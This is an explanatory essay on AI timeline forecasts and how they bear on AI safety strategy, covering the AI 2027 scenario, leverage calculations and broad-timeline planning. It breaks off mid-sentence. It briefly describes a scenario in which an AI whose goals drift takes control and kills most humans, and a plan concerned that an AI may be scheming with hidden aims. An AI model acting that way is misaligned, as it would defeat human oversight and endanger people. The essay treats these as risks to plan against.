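# How short AI timelines shape AI safety strategy, and how forecasters revise when dates pass

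## What an AI timeline is and when a date has been missed

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, or have some stated effect on the world. People usually quote a single year, though a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. People who work on AI safety use these forecasts to plan. Someone who expects transformative AI (AI able to cause civilisation-wide change, such as doubling the rate of technological progress) in three years will choose different research and give students different advice than someone who expects it in thirty. During the 2020s, many of them came to expect transformative AI soon. They have since moved their dates both earlier and later, and the most famous of those dates is now close.

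"The AI safety community" is a loose name for several overlapping groups. Its researchers work at non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, and on safety teams at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Foundations and individual donors pay for much of the non-profit work. Career advisers, the best known being 80,000 Hours, steer graduates towards the field, and university clubs such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team introduce undergraduates to it. Some of those who stay train through fellowships. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit, directs newcomers to a course in AI governance, the MATS research programme, and policy fellowships run by Horizon and RAND. Much of the community's debate happens in public, in newsletters and on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum.

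### Mode, median and interval

The philosopher Toby Ord works through one published timeline in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay of 2026. It belongs to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project and whom Ord describes as a leading figure among people with short timelines. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo spread his probability over the years in which AI might become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Three figures describe the resulting curve:

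- The mode, which is the single likeliest year, was 2028. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then.
- The median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance, was 2030.
- The 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. It starts where the accumulated probability reaches 10% and ends where it reaches 90%, so a tenth of the probability lies on either side.

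These figures differ because the probability distribution is skewed. A milestone that nobody has reached cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive any number of years from now. Probability is therefore concentrated in the next few years and declines slowly afterwards, and this long right tail makes the median later than the mode. As a result, Kokotajlo expected even his most likely year to pass without the event, since a 27% chance of arrival by 2028 leaves 73% for later or never.

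### Time until what?

A distribution means little until the forecaster names the event. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, listed six events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines. They include the building of a system with some particular ability, a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones. It defines the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher by what an AI company would prefer to do without, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by what the AI can do:

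- Automated Coder: the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is the wording of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made this their main forecasting target.
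- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: the AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the level that Kokotajlo's curve describes. Such AI could also automate all white-collar work.

Forecasters disagree about how far apart these milestones are. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was only about a year later. The gap is small because he expects AI that can do AI research to help build its successors faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anyone who doubts this will happen, or who thinks most office work will take longer to automate than coding, has reason to put many years between the two.

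Other forecasters put many years between a software milestone and a general one. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel about both for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. For AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work), the experts' median was 2050. The institute's strict test for AGI required a system on sale to the public that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel would also have to agree that such a system existed. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100,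 which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the even odds for 2050 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by then, so the panel was a little less bullish than the date suggests.

The wording of a question can by itself move a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median estimate was a 50% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047. When asked when it would be possible to automate all occupations, the researchers gave only a 20% chance by 2079. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. The article suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping certain jobs, such as the priesthood, regardless of what machines could do, or may not have thought hard about the questions.

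AGI remains a vague milestone even as it gets nearer. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside: hikers can see it clearly from the valley but cannot say exactly when they have entered it. Early in 2026 *Nature* published an argument that the best existing models already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but thought the question debatable. A deadline can therefore arrive while forecasters still disagree about whether the event has happened.

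### How "short" and "long" changed meaning

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described how much the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines had changed in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should start early because it would take a long time. People with long timelines answered that nothing pointed to such AI in the next 30 years or so. Toner recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

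By 2025 both camps had shortened their timelines. In January of that year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. As an example of a long timeline, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. A 20-year timeline would once have put Erdil at the edge of the short camp. "Short timelines" now generally means that transformative AI is likely, or likely enough to plan around, within about five years of the time of speaking. A person who had short timelines in 2020 and again in 2026 could therefore have been talking about entirely different years.

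The average forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away in 2024. In December 2024, its users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. 80,000 Hours, which charted the fall, warns against reading much into the exact dates. Metaculus's definition of AGI requires general robotic skills, which makes it harder to meet than the automation of remote work, but it is too easy in other respects because it omits long projects and original science. The people who answer also seem to be unusually interested in AI. The evidence that forecasts have shortened is stronger than the evidence for any particular date, since all five kinds of expert that 80,000 Hours looked at had shortened their estimates.

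Timelines did not shorten for everyone. One reader of Toner's essay objected that they had shortened only in the tech circles Toner knew. The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, and they had laughed. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median was 2050, is more systematic evidence that some informed people still hold long timelines.

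### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known short-timeline forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a story about how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In the story, clumsy AI agents appear in 2025 and begin to speed up AI research in 2026. Early in 2027 they come close to automating all coding, and China steals the leading model. The AI then improves itself recursively and reaches superintelligence within about a year, while its goals drift away from those its makers intended. The story splits into two endings when a joint company and government committee votes on whether to slow down. In one, the company races on, AI gains control of nearly everything, and in 2030 it kills almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the other, the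 company pauses for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and ends up with systems that do what they should. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

*AI 2027* never claimed confidence about the year. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable, called it an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which leaves roughly a one in five chance of things going that fast or faster. His co-author Eli Lifland said in episode 50 of AXRP that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Lifland said the median had moved later by the time they published, but that moving the whole plot back would have taken a great deal of work.

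Many newspapers nonetheless treated 2027 as a firm prediction, and then reported a retreat from it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists the errors, which include comparing the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's mode in April 2025 was 2027, and his median in January 2026 was December 2030. Comparing the two suggests a slip of about three and a half years, if a bare year is taken as its midpoint. But his median in April 2025 was 2028, so his median had moved by about two and a half years.

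### Three kinds of missed date

People say that a forecast "missed" in at least three different situations, and they should count very differently against the forecaster.

The clearest kind of miss is a confident prediction that failed, where the forecaster put most of the probability before a deadline and the deadline passed without the event. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects examples, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the site's editors had settled five forecasts and graded four as missed. But they choose the most prominent public claims, and five is a tiny sample, so the result doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general. Some confident predictions are still open. In February 2025 Amodei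 said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If such AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, his forecast will still be more or less intact, but if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the forecast will have failed.

When a median date passes without the event, it counts much less against the forecaster. The forecaster gave even odds of that happening, and a well-calibrated forecaster should see it happen with about half of such dates, so a single case is little evidence of poor calibration. Events can also arrive before the median date, which everyday talk of "missed" dates tends to leave out. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected that AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, but 80,000 Hours judged that it could do so by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023. Anyone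 who counts only the dates that passed without the event will conclude that forecasters always predict too early.

Another kind of date is the illustrative year, which an author picks to make a story concrete. *AI 2027* is the standard example. When such a year passes, it doesn't prove wrong anyone who gave it well under even odds, but the story's details can be checked long before the year ends. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the story places within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

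Deliberate delays make it harder to judge whether a forecast has missed its date. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies hold AI back, those forecasts no longer apply and nobody can score them as wrong. This approach is reasonable because it separates predictions about technology from predictions about politics, but after a partial slowdown, a forecaster could blame politics for an error about technology. Forecasters can largely prevent this by stating in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

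As of December 2026, the best-known date, 2027, has not yet come, so nobody has missed it. It was Kokotajlo's median for AGI from late 2022 until early 2025, but only his mode by the time the scenario appeared. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all judged that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody slows development substantially, and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If 2027 ends with neither milestone reached and no substantial slowdown, the scenario's illustrative year and Kokotajlo's old median will both have passed. That outcome would count more against the November forecast than against either of those, because Lifland and colleagues judged the Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027.

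## The case for acting as if transformative AI will come soon

A person can think transformative AI probably won't arrive in the next three years and still spend most of their time preparing in case it does. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, defends roughly this position. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* argued that people should plan for a wide range of dates. Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thought a given amount of work would do more good if AI came early, and his case depends on that claim at least as much as on the probabilities.

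### The planning rule

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. To value a plan, a planner multiplies the probability of each arrival date by the plan's leverage at that date, then adds up the products:

value of a plan = sum over all dates of (probability of the date × leverage of the plan at that date)

A hypothetical foundation sees a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years and a 75% chance that it arrives later. A researcher it funds to prepare for early arrival does 6 units of good if AI comes early, while one preparing for late arrival does 1 unit if AI comes late. Neither does any good in the other case. The early work has an expected value of 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 units, twice the late work's 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, even though late arrival is three times as likely.

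Taken literally, these figures imply that the foundation should spend everything on work for early arrival. But the first few researchers on a problem usually each achieve more than the hundredth. Suppose that each doubling of staff on either kind of work adds a fixed amount of good, and that this amount is six times as large for early-arrival work if AI arrives early as for late-arrival work if it arrives late. The best split is then in proportion to the two products, with two thirds of the staff on early arrival and one third on late.

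The answer depends heavily on the leverage ratio of 6. With a ratio of 2, work aimed at early arrival would get only 40% of the staff. In general, that work comes out ahead when its leverage ratio exceeds the odds against early arrival. Someone who gives early arrival a 5% chance would therefore need a ratio above 19 to favor it, compared with 3 for someone at 25% and 1 for someone at 50%.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early 2026, Greenblatt raised his chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, though he warned that these guesses were unstable. The change reduces the leverage advantage he needs to justify focusing on early arrival from nearly 6 to about 2.5. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues of a similar milestone in 2027 rested partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic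 was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anyone who puts early arrival above 50% can justify focusing on it even if that work has somewhat less leverage.

### A master's degree, with numbers

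Trevor Levin, in the newsletter Multiplier, applied the rule to whether to start a two-year master's degree in January 2027, a decision many young people in AI policy face. He assumed the degree would make its holder 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. A planner who looks only at a median date for transformative AI, say the end of 2033, gets a tie, because seven years of work without the degree equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

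Levin made two changes to this calculation. First, he used the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI instead of the date when AI reaches some ability. Some of those decisions, such as how to use the AI, come after it exists. He took rough figures for the timing of the decisions, which Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation. Second, compared with the years from 2029 to 2036, he gave earlier years three times the leverage and later years a third.

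| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the leverage weights, the degree is worth taking, because the student misses the 15% of decisions that fall before 2029 but gains 40% of the next 45%, or 18%. With the weights, the student gives up 44% to gain about 17%, so the degree is no longer worth taking.

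Levin adapted the weights from a 2024 internal survey at the funder Coefficient Giving that had asked a slightly different question, and he says they could be totally wrong. But the conclusion about the degree doesn't require precise weights. Skipping it is better if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, so even a modest edge for the early years is enough. The same edge would not justify giving up something with a much larger benefit, and Levin doesn't say that nobody should study.

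### Neglect

The oldest argument for a leverage advantage predates the current wave of AI. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people should, all else being equal, prefer to work on risks that might come early. His reasons were that nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks later.

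Oscar Delaney makes the same point about AI in *What timelines to act on*. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the people who prepared for it will mostly be those who are preparing now. If it arrives in 2040, governments and many newcomers will have had more than a decade to take an interest, so one person working today will account for a much smaller share of the total effort.

This argument is sound for work done once, such as writing a safety test, but much weaker for work that compounds. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that a longer wait gives the community time to grow its money, staff and knowledge. Suppose the field will be four times as large by the time transformative AI arrives, and that each doubling of the field adds the same amount of good. One more researcher at that point would add a quarter as much good as one more today.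 But if someone recruits a researcher now, and that researcher brings in others at the field's rate of growth, the field will have four more researchers by then, and the two effects cancel.

Whether the two effects cancel depends on why the field grows. If it grows because its members train successors, the value of recruiting now offsets the loss from crowding. If it grows because heads of government become frightened and hire thousands of people, an extra student group in 2026 contributes little to that growth, and the neglect argument still holds. Both are surely happening to some extent, and I doubt anyone has measured the proportions.

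### Danger

Greenblatt also expects early arrival to be riskier, and thinks most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier situations. Delaney calls a version of this argument "firefighting". Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall may think most of the danger lies in unusually fast scenarios, where nobody has had time to prepare. Half of their probability of catastrophe might fall before a date by which they give AI only a 20% chance of arriving. If they care most about preventing catastrophe, they should prepare for AI to arrive around then.

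But people cannot always improve a dangerous situation. Delaney mentions a model in which the chance of success rises with effort along an S-shaped curve, which is flat when either failure or success is nearly certain and steep in between. On the standard version of this curve, a little extra effort raises the chance of success in proportion to the chance of success times the chance of failure. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% with early arrival and 10% with late arrival, extra effort raises the chance of success nearly three times as much in the early case. If the risks are 95% and 50%, it does about five times as much in the late case.

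The danger argument therefore works for people who are moderately worried, but it can reverse for those who think early arrival almost certainly means disaster. They have reason to work on slower scenarios, where there is still a chance of avoiding it. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs" and lists it among the reasons for acting on longer timelines. Greenblatt acknowledges that the argument is sensitive to his own views on risk.

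Survival is also more valuable in some scenarios. Forethought thinks a world that avoids an AI takeover in 2027 would be more prone to extreme concentration of power than one that avoids it in 2035, which removes part of the advantage of focusing on early scenarios. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to a similar counterargument, that longer timelines deserve more attention if a large share of work should go into making a good future better rather than preventing a terrible one, and if that work has more leverage when there is more time. He doesn't currently accept either premise but says he is very uncertain.

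### Known companies and known techniques

Someone preparing for AI in 2028 has a good idea of which companies will build it, what techniques they will use and who will hold office, whereas someone preparing for 2045 has to guess. In a 2022 essay on governance under different timelines, which Delaney cites, Siméon Campos gave an 85% chance that if AGI came before 2030, it would be built by an organisation already trying to build it, and counted fewer than 15 such companies. Someone planning for a short timeline can therefore name the people they need to persuade. Greenblatt adds that people think more concretely about the near future and may make fewer mistakes about it.

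Acting as if transformative AI will come soon helps only if the situation stays stable long enough for the plan to work, and the planners' own writing gives some reason to doubt that it will. Alex Lintz's *The Game Board has been Flipped* (2025) argued that the events of a few months had made many existing governance strategies obsolete. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, OpenAI had shown that models improve when they run for longer on a problem, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched the method at far lower cost. Lintz had thought China was about two years behind the United States and now put the gap at roughly 3 to 12 months.

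Advice about communicating with the public changed even more. Campos had recommended against publicising the risks of AGI to the general public if timelines were short, for fear of drawing governments into the race. Just over two years later Lintz, who also expected AGI soon, put public communication first in his list of priorities and included building a mass movement. The two recommendations do not strictly contradict each other, because Campos's applied only while governments knew little about AGI. But plans for near dates, though they can be specific, go out of date quickly, and a planner who followed Campos's advice closely in 2023 would have had to reverse course soon afterwards.

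Safety advocates may also know who will make a decision but be unable to influence them. Delaney notes that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to safety advocates has a reason to work towards a later date, when someone else may be in charge.

### Changing course later

Planners can recover more easily from expecting transformative AI too early than from expecting it too late. If they prepare for 2028 and it hasn't arrived by then, they can start preparing for 2035, but if they prepare for 2035 and it arrives in 2028, they have no time left. Delaney calls this option value.

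The asymmetry is stronger than it first appears. Suppose a group of fixed size gives even odds to transformative AI arriving in five years or in ten. If it hasn't arrived after five years, everyone will spend the next five preparing for the later date. The two dates therefore get equal work only if the whole group spends the first five years preparing for the earlier one.

Real groups can grow, though, and some of the work that makes them grow has to start early. Delaney makes an exception for community building, which he says "cannot be speedrun at the end". Ord named the general problem "serial depth" in an earlier essay on the timing of work against existential risk. Some tasks consist of steps that people must take one after another, so adding money or staff at the end doesn't make up for starting late. A student has to learn the field before doing research in it, and usually has to do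 research before supervising anyone else's.

Suppose a first-year undergraduate needs eight years to become a research team leader. If the field stops recruiting students in 2026 and starts again in 2030, it will have few new team leaders from 2034 to 2038, and no amount of funding in 2030 could replace them. Restarting would also be slow, because the organisers of the old courses and clubs would have graduated and taken other jobs. The gap would do almost no harm if transformative AI arrived before 2034, but a great deal if it arrived in 2036.

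I think this objection succeeds against closing such programmes but is much weaker against shrinking them. A planner who devotes most effort to preparing for early arrival can still keep enough teachers and organisers to expand later. Delaney's argument leaves out the cost of funding them in the meantime, without which the planner couldn't change course.

### What carries over

Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful, and mostly harmless, if AI comes late. He thinks work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. Forethought partly agrees, arguing that research done for an early date also builds a group of researchers who can move on to other problems.

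If a researcher in the foundation example prepares for early arrival and still does half a unit of good when AI comes late, the value of the early work rises by 0.75 × 0.5, from 1.5 to about 1.9. If the same work instead does one unit of harm in the late scenario, its value falls to 0.75, and its advantage over the late work disappears. The case for early work therefore depends a good deal on whether short-term plans cause lasting damage. A safety test probably doesn't, but a campaign that ties AI safety to one political party might. Lintz warned that courting the American right could alienate the left, which might be back in power before the most important decisions are made.

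Long-term research may also carry over better than Greenblatt supposes. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that researchers should keep working on theories that humans could not finish for decades, because capable AI may be able to finish them. People could at least use an incomplete research programme to direct the AI's work. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters.

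Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for AGI within three years, replied that this would change which long-term research is worth doing. He said the people behind such research need credibility with the leaders of AI companies, because someone has to decide to spend the AI researchers' time on it. He said they should also prepare to supervise AI researchers, and put off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. Another commenter, John Wentworth, doubted that company leaders would matter so much, since outsiders can use publicly available models for their own research. That holds only as long as the companies keep selling their best models and outsiders can afford enough computing power.

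A third commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that half-finished theory has some value but guessed that short timelines make it ten times less useful. Working on it also takes time away from testing existing systems and from policy. Applied to Nesov's argument, the foundation's figures imply that long-term research would need to do 3 units of good in the early scenario to match the early work. That is half as much as work designed for that scenario would do. This seems a lot to expect from an unfinished theory, though it may be possible for a few people whose skills suit no other work.

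### What planners concluded

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in *What's the short timeline plan?* that somebody should have a plan for AI replacing a top researcher at a leading AI company in 2027. This was his median forecast, but he thought a chance of more than about 10% was enough to justify planning for such a scenario. He imagined an AI company that sincerely expected AGI by 2027 and promised to follow his advice as long as it delayed the company by no more than three months.

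His answer assumes, pessimistically, that researchers make no major breakthroughs in safety, governments adopt no major laws or treaties, and AI companies keep racing with roughly the techniques they have. At a minimum, the companies must then stop anyone from stealing their most advanced models, and the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully scheming, that is, pursuing hidden aims of its own. If both conditions hold, people can use that AI to help make its successors safe. He compares the plan to making sure a car has brakes before thinking about airbags. Most of the measures he proposes are improved versions of existing ones, such as closer monitoring, better tests and stronger security.

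Hobbhahn called his suggestions nowhere near sufficient and urged AI companies to publish detailed plans that outsiders could criticise. The plan's assumptions make it robust against bad luck, but they also exclude some work that might matter a great deal. For example, because the plan assumes that governments will do little, it leaves out efforts to persuade them to do more.

Campos argued in 2022 that if AGI was coming before 2030, people should accept riskier strategies, because they had less time to explore the alternatives and couldn't wait for slow, safe ones to work. Campos put a 75% chance on riskier strategies being more promising if AGI came before 2030 than if it came later. The same essay favoured persuading AI companies over lobbying national governments, and recruiting senior researchers and highly motivated young people over general community building. Campos still wanted large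 funders to hedge against later dates.

The advice to take more risks depends on a confident forecast more than any other part of the short-timeline case does. A failed gamble can do harm whether AI arrives early or late, and if the chance of early arrival is 25%, there is a 75% chance that the people who gambled would have had time for something safer. The arguments from neglect, danger and option value don't require anyone to gamble.

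Lintz thought that even a 30% chance of AGI in under four years could be enough to make short timelines a top priority, and that people should heavily discount plans that take several years to produce results. Delaney, more tentative, found the reasons for acting on short timelines "a bit stronger". He suggested planning for a 30th-percentile date, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. On Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026, that date fell shortly after 2028. Delaney regarded the percentile as a shortcut, since in principle a planner should weigh every date, and he didn't think everyone should use the same percentile. An employee of a leading AI company can do something useful within a year, while a high-school student mostly can't. He would therefore have the employee prepare for an early date and the student for a later one, even if they agreed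 about when AI will arrive.

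## The case for planning across a wide range of dates

Delaney's 30th percentile still reduces a forecast to one year, whereas Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues for planning across the whole range of dates. Ord agreed that governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. But he thought people already working on AI safety were hedging strongly against it, and worried that some had gone further and were betting on it.

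### Why the range is wide

Ord's first premise is that informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who confidently expects it within a narrow range of years must think that equally informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Ord finds this unreasonable, since the other side in such a disagreement is closer to the truth about half the time. Some of the people who disagree also draw on evidence from fields that no single forecaster knows well.

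His second premise is that the forecasters are themselves unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks it would be reasonable for a planner to average the three. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 were even less certain. The 80% intervals of their combined forecasts for AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people ranged from years to centuries.

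Ord concludes that most people should have a broad distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, and plan for the whole range. His own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July, he kept the 2038 median but said he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. One of his reasons for expecting a longer wait is that AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding, where it can try a problem many times, check the answer and learn from what worked. That method is impractical for learning to run a café at a profit, because the AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

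A single date leaves out much of this uncertainty. Ord divided Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution by American presidential terms and found a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord also warns politicians against picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't clear until the events have begun.

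The first premise held up well in November 2026. After Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objected that METR's evidence concerned only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because data from other fields may take a long time to collect. The November update also shows that forecasters can easily be too confident about the near future. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of the AI-driven acceleration that the group later inferred from METR's report below 4%.

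But a broad distribution isn't enough to settle what to do. Ord's and Kokotajlo's are both broad, yet early in 2026 Ord gave about a 20% chance of AI arriving within five years and Kokotajlo about 50%. Much of the breadth comes from the distant tail, and whether AI arrives in 2060 or 2120 hardly affects what anyone should do in 2027. Greenblatt could therefore accept most of Ord's argument and still advise most people to focus on early dates.

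### Is there time to write a book?

After Ord published *The Precipice*, his book about the largest risks to humanity, he believed for a while that AI was too close for him to write another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it, then wait for publication and at least another year for people to act on it. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within those five years, so:

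expected value of the book = 0.8 × its value if it comes out in time

The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. Ord has a one-in-five chance of regretting that he wrote it, but he points out that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't make the decision wrong.

The 80% figure is a little high because it is based on the whole benefit arriving in the fifth year. On Ord's forecast, the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived falls from 80% in 2031 to 50% in 2038. If that decline is steady and the book's influence builds evenly over the same period, the book keeps about 65% of its value.

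Ord also accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Taking both into account, he guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time. He bases this guess on his observation that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and has no data to support it.

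### The same book with nearer dates

The figure is much lower for someone who shares the November forecasts. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, which would leave a book begun now with at most 35–65% of its value. That discount covers only the first of the book's five years. If such AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, it might still arrive by the end of 2031. At even odds of that, 17.5–32.5% of the book's value would remain.

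The table's last column gives the advantage the book would need over a quick project that is certain to pay off before AI arrives.

| Forecast | Chance that AI comes first | Value the book keeps | Advantage the book needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Greenblatt | 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| November 2026, low end | 67.5% | 32.5% | 3.1 times |
| November 2026, high end | 82.5% | 17.5% | 5.7 times |

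The forecasts refer to somewhat different milestones, and Greenblatt's is for the full automation of AI research. Still, using the most aggressive forecast instead of Ord's raises the required advantage less than fivefold. In the July interview, Ord said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value and still be worth doing if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. A project with a tenfold advantage meets the requirement in every row.

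It is harder to defend once leverage is included. If work before 2029 does three times as much good as later work, as Levin assumed, every figure in the last column triples. The required advantage is then about 4 on Ord's forecast, 9 at the low end of the November range and 17 at the high end. A tenfold advantage is just enough at the low end but too small at the high end.

Much therefore depends on how often slow projects really are ten times better. Ord's examples are encouraging, but he chose them knowing that they had succeeded. One is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Someone deciding whether to found an organisation today has to include those that fail in the average. Organisations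 that grow by compounding also do much of their good late, so AI arriving early would reduce their impact by more than the five-year calculation suggests.

The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. For a writer who otherwise accepts the November dates but sees a one in four chance of a slowdown lasting beyond 2031, the book still keeps 38–49% of its value, about half of Ord's figure.

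Forecasts can change far faster than anyone can write a book. On 16 August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that its writers' dates had barely changed. Their November update followed 86 days later, about a twentieth of the time it takes to write a book. An author can reduce the risk by publishing parts of the argument along the way and reconsidering the project each year, options that Ord's all-or-nothing calculation leaves out.

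### Slow projects in a changed world

Besides books, Ord's list of slow projects includes founding a research field, organisation or movement, doing foundational research, completing a PhD, making a major career change, rising through a large organisation or government, and training promising students. He recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice.

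Some problems also need years of thought before anyone finds a workable answer. If the United States and China signed a treaty to limit AI, each would need a way to check that the other was complying, and many people dismiss this as impossible after less than a day's thought. Ord's counterexample is from the Cold War, when the two superpowers wanted to reduce the number of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Eventually someone suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suggests that the United States and China could destroy matching quantities of AI chips in the same way.

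Ord thinks the world could look very different by 2035. The leading companies may have gone bankrupt, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. China may have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. Unemployment may have reached double digits and changed what voters want from governments. Ord therefore advises people who take late dates seriously to do several things differently:

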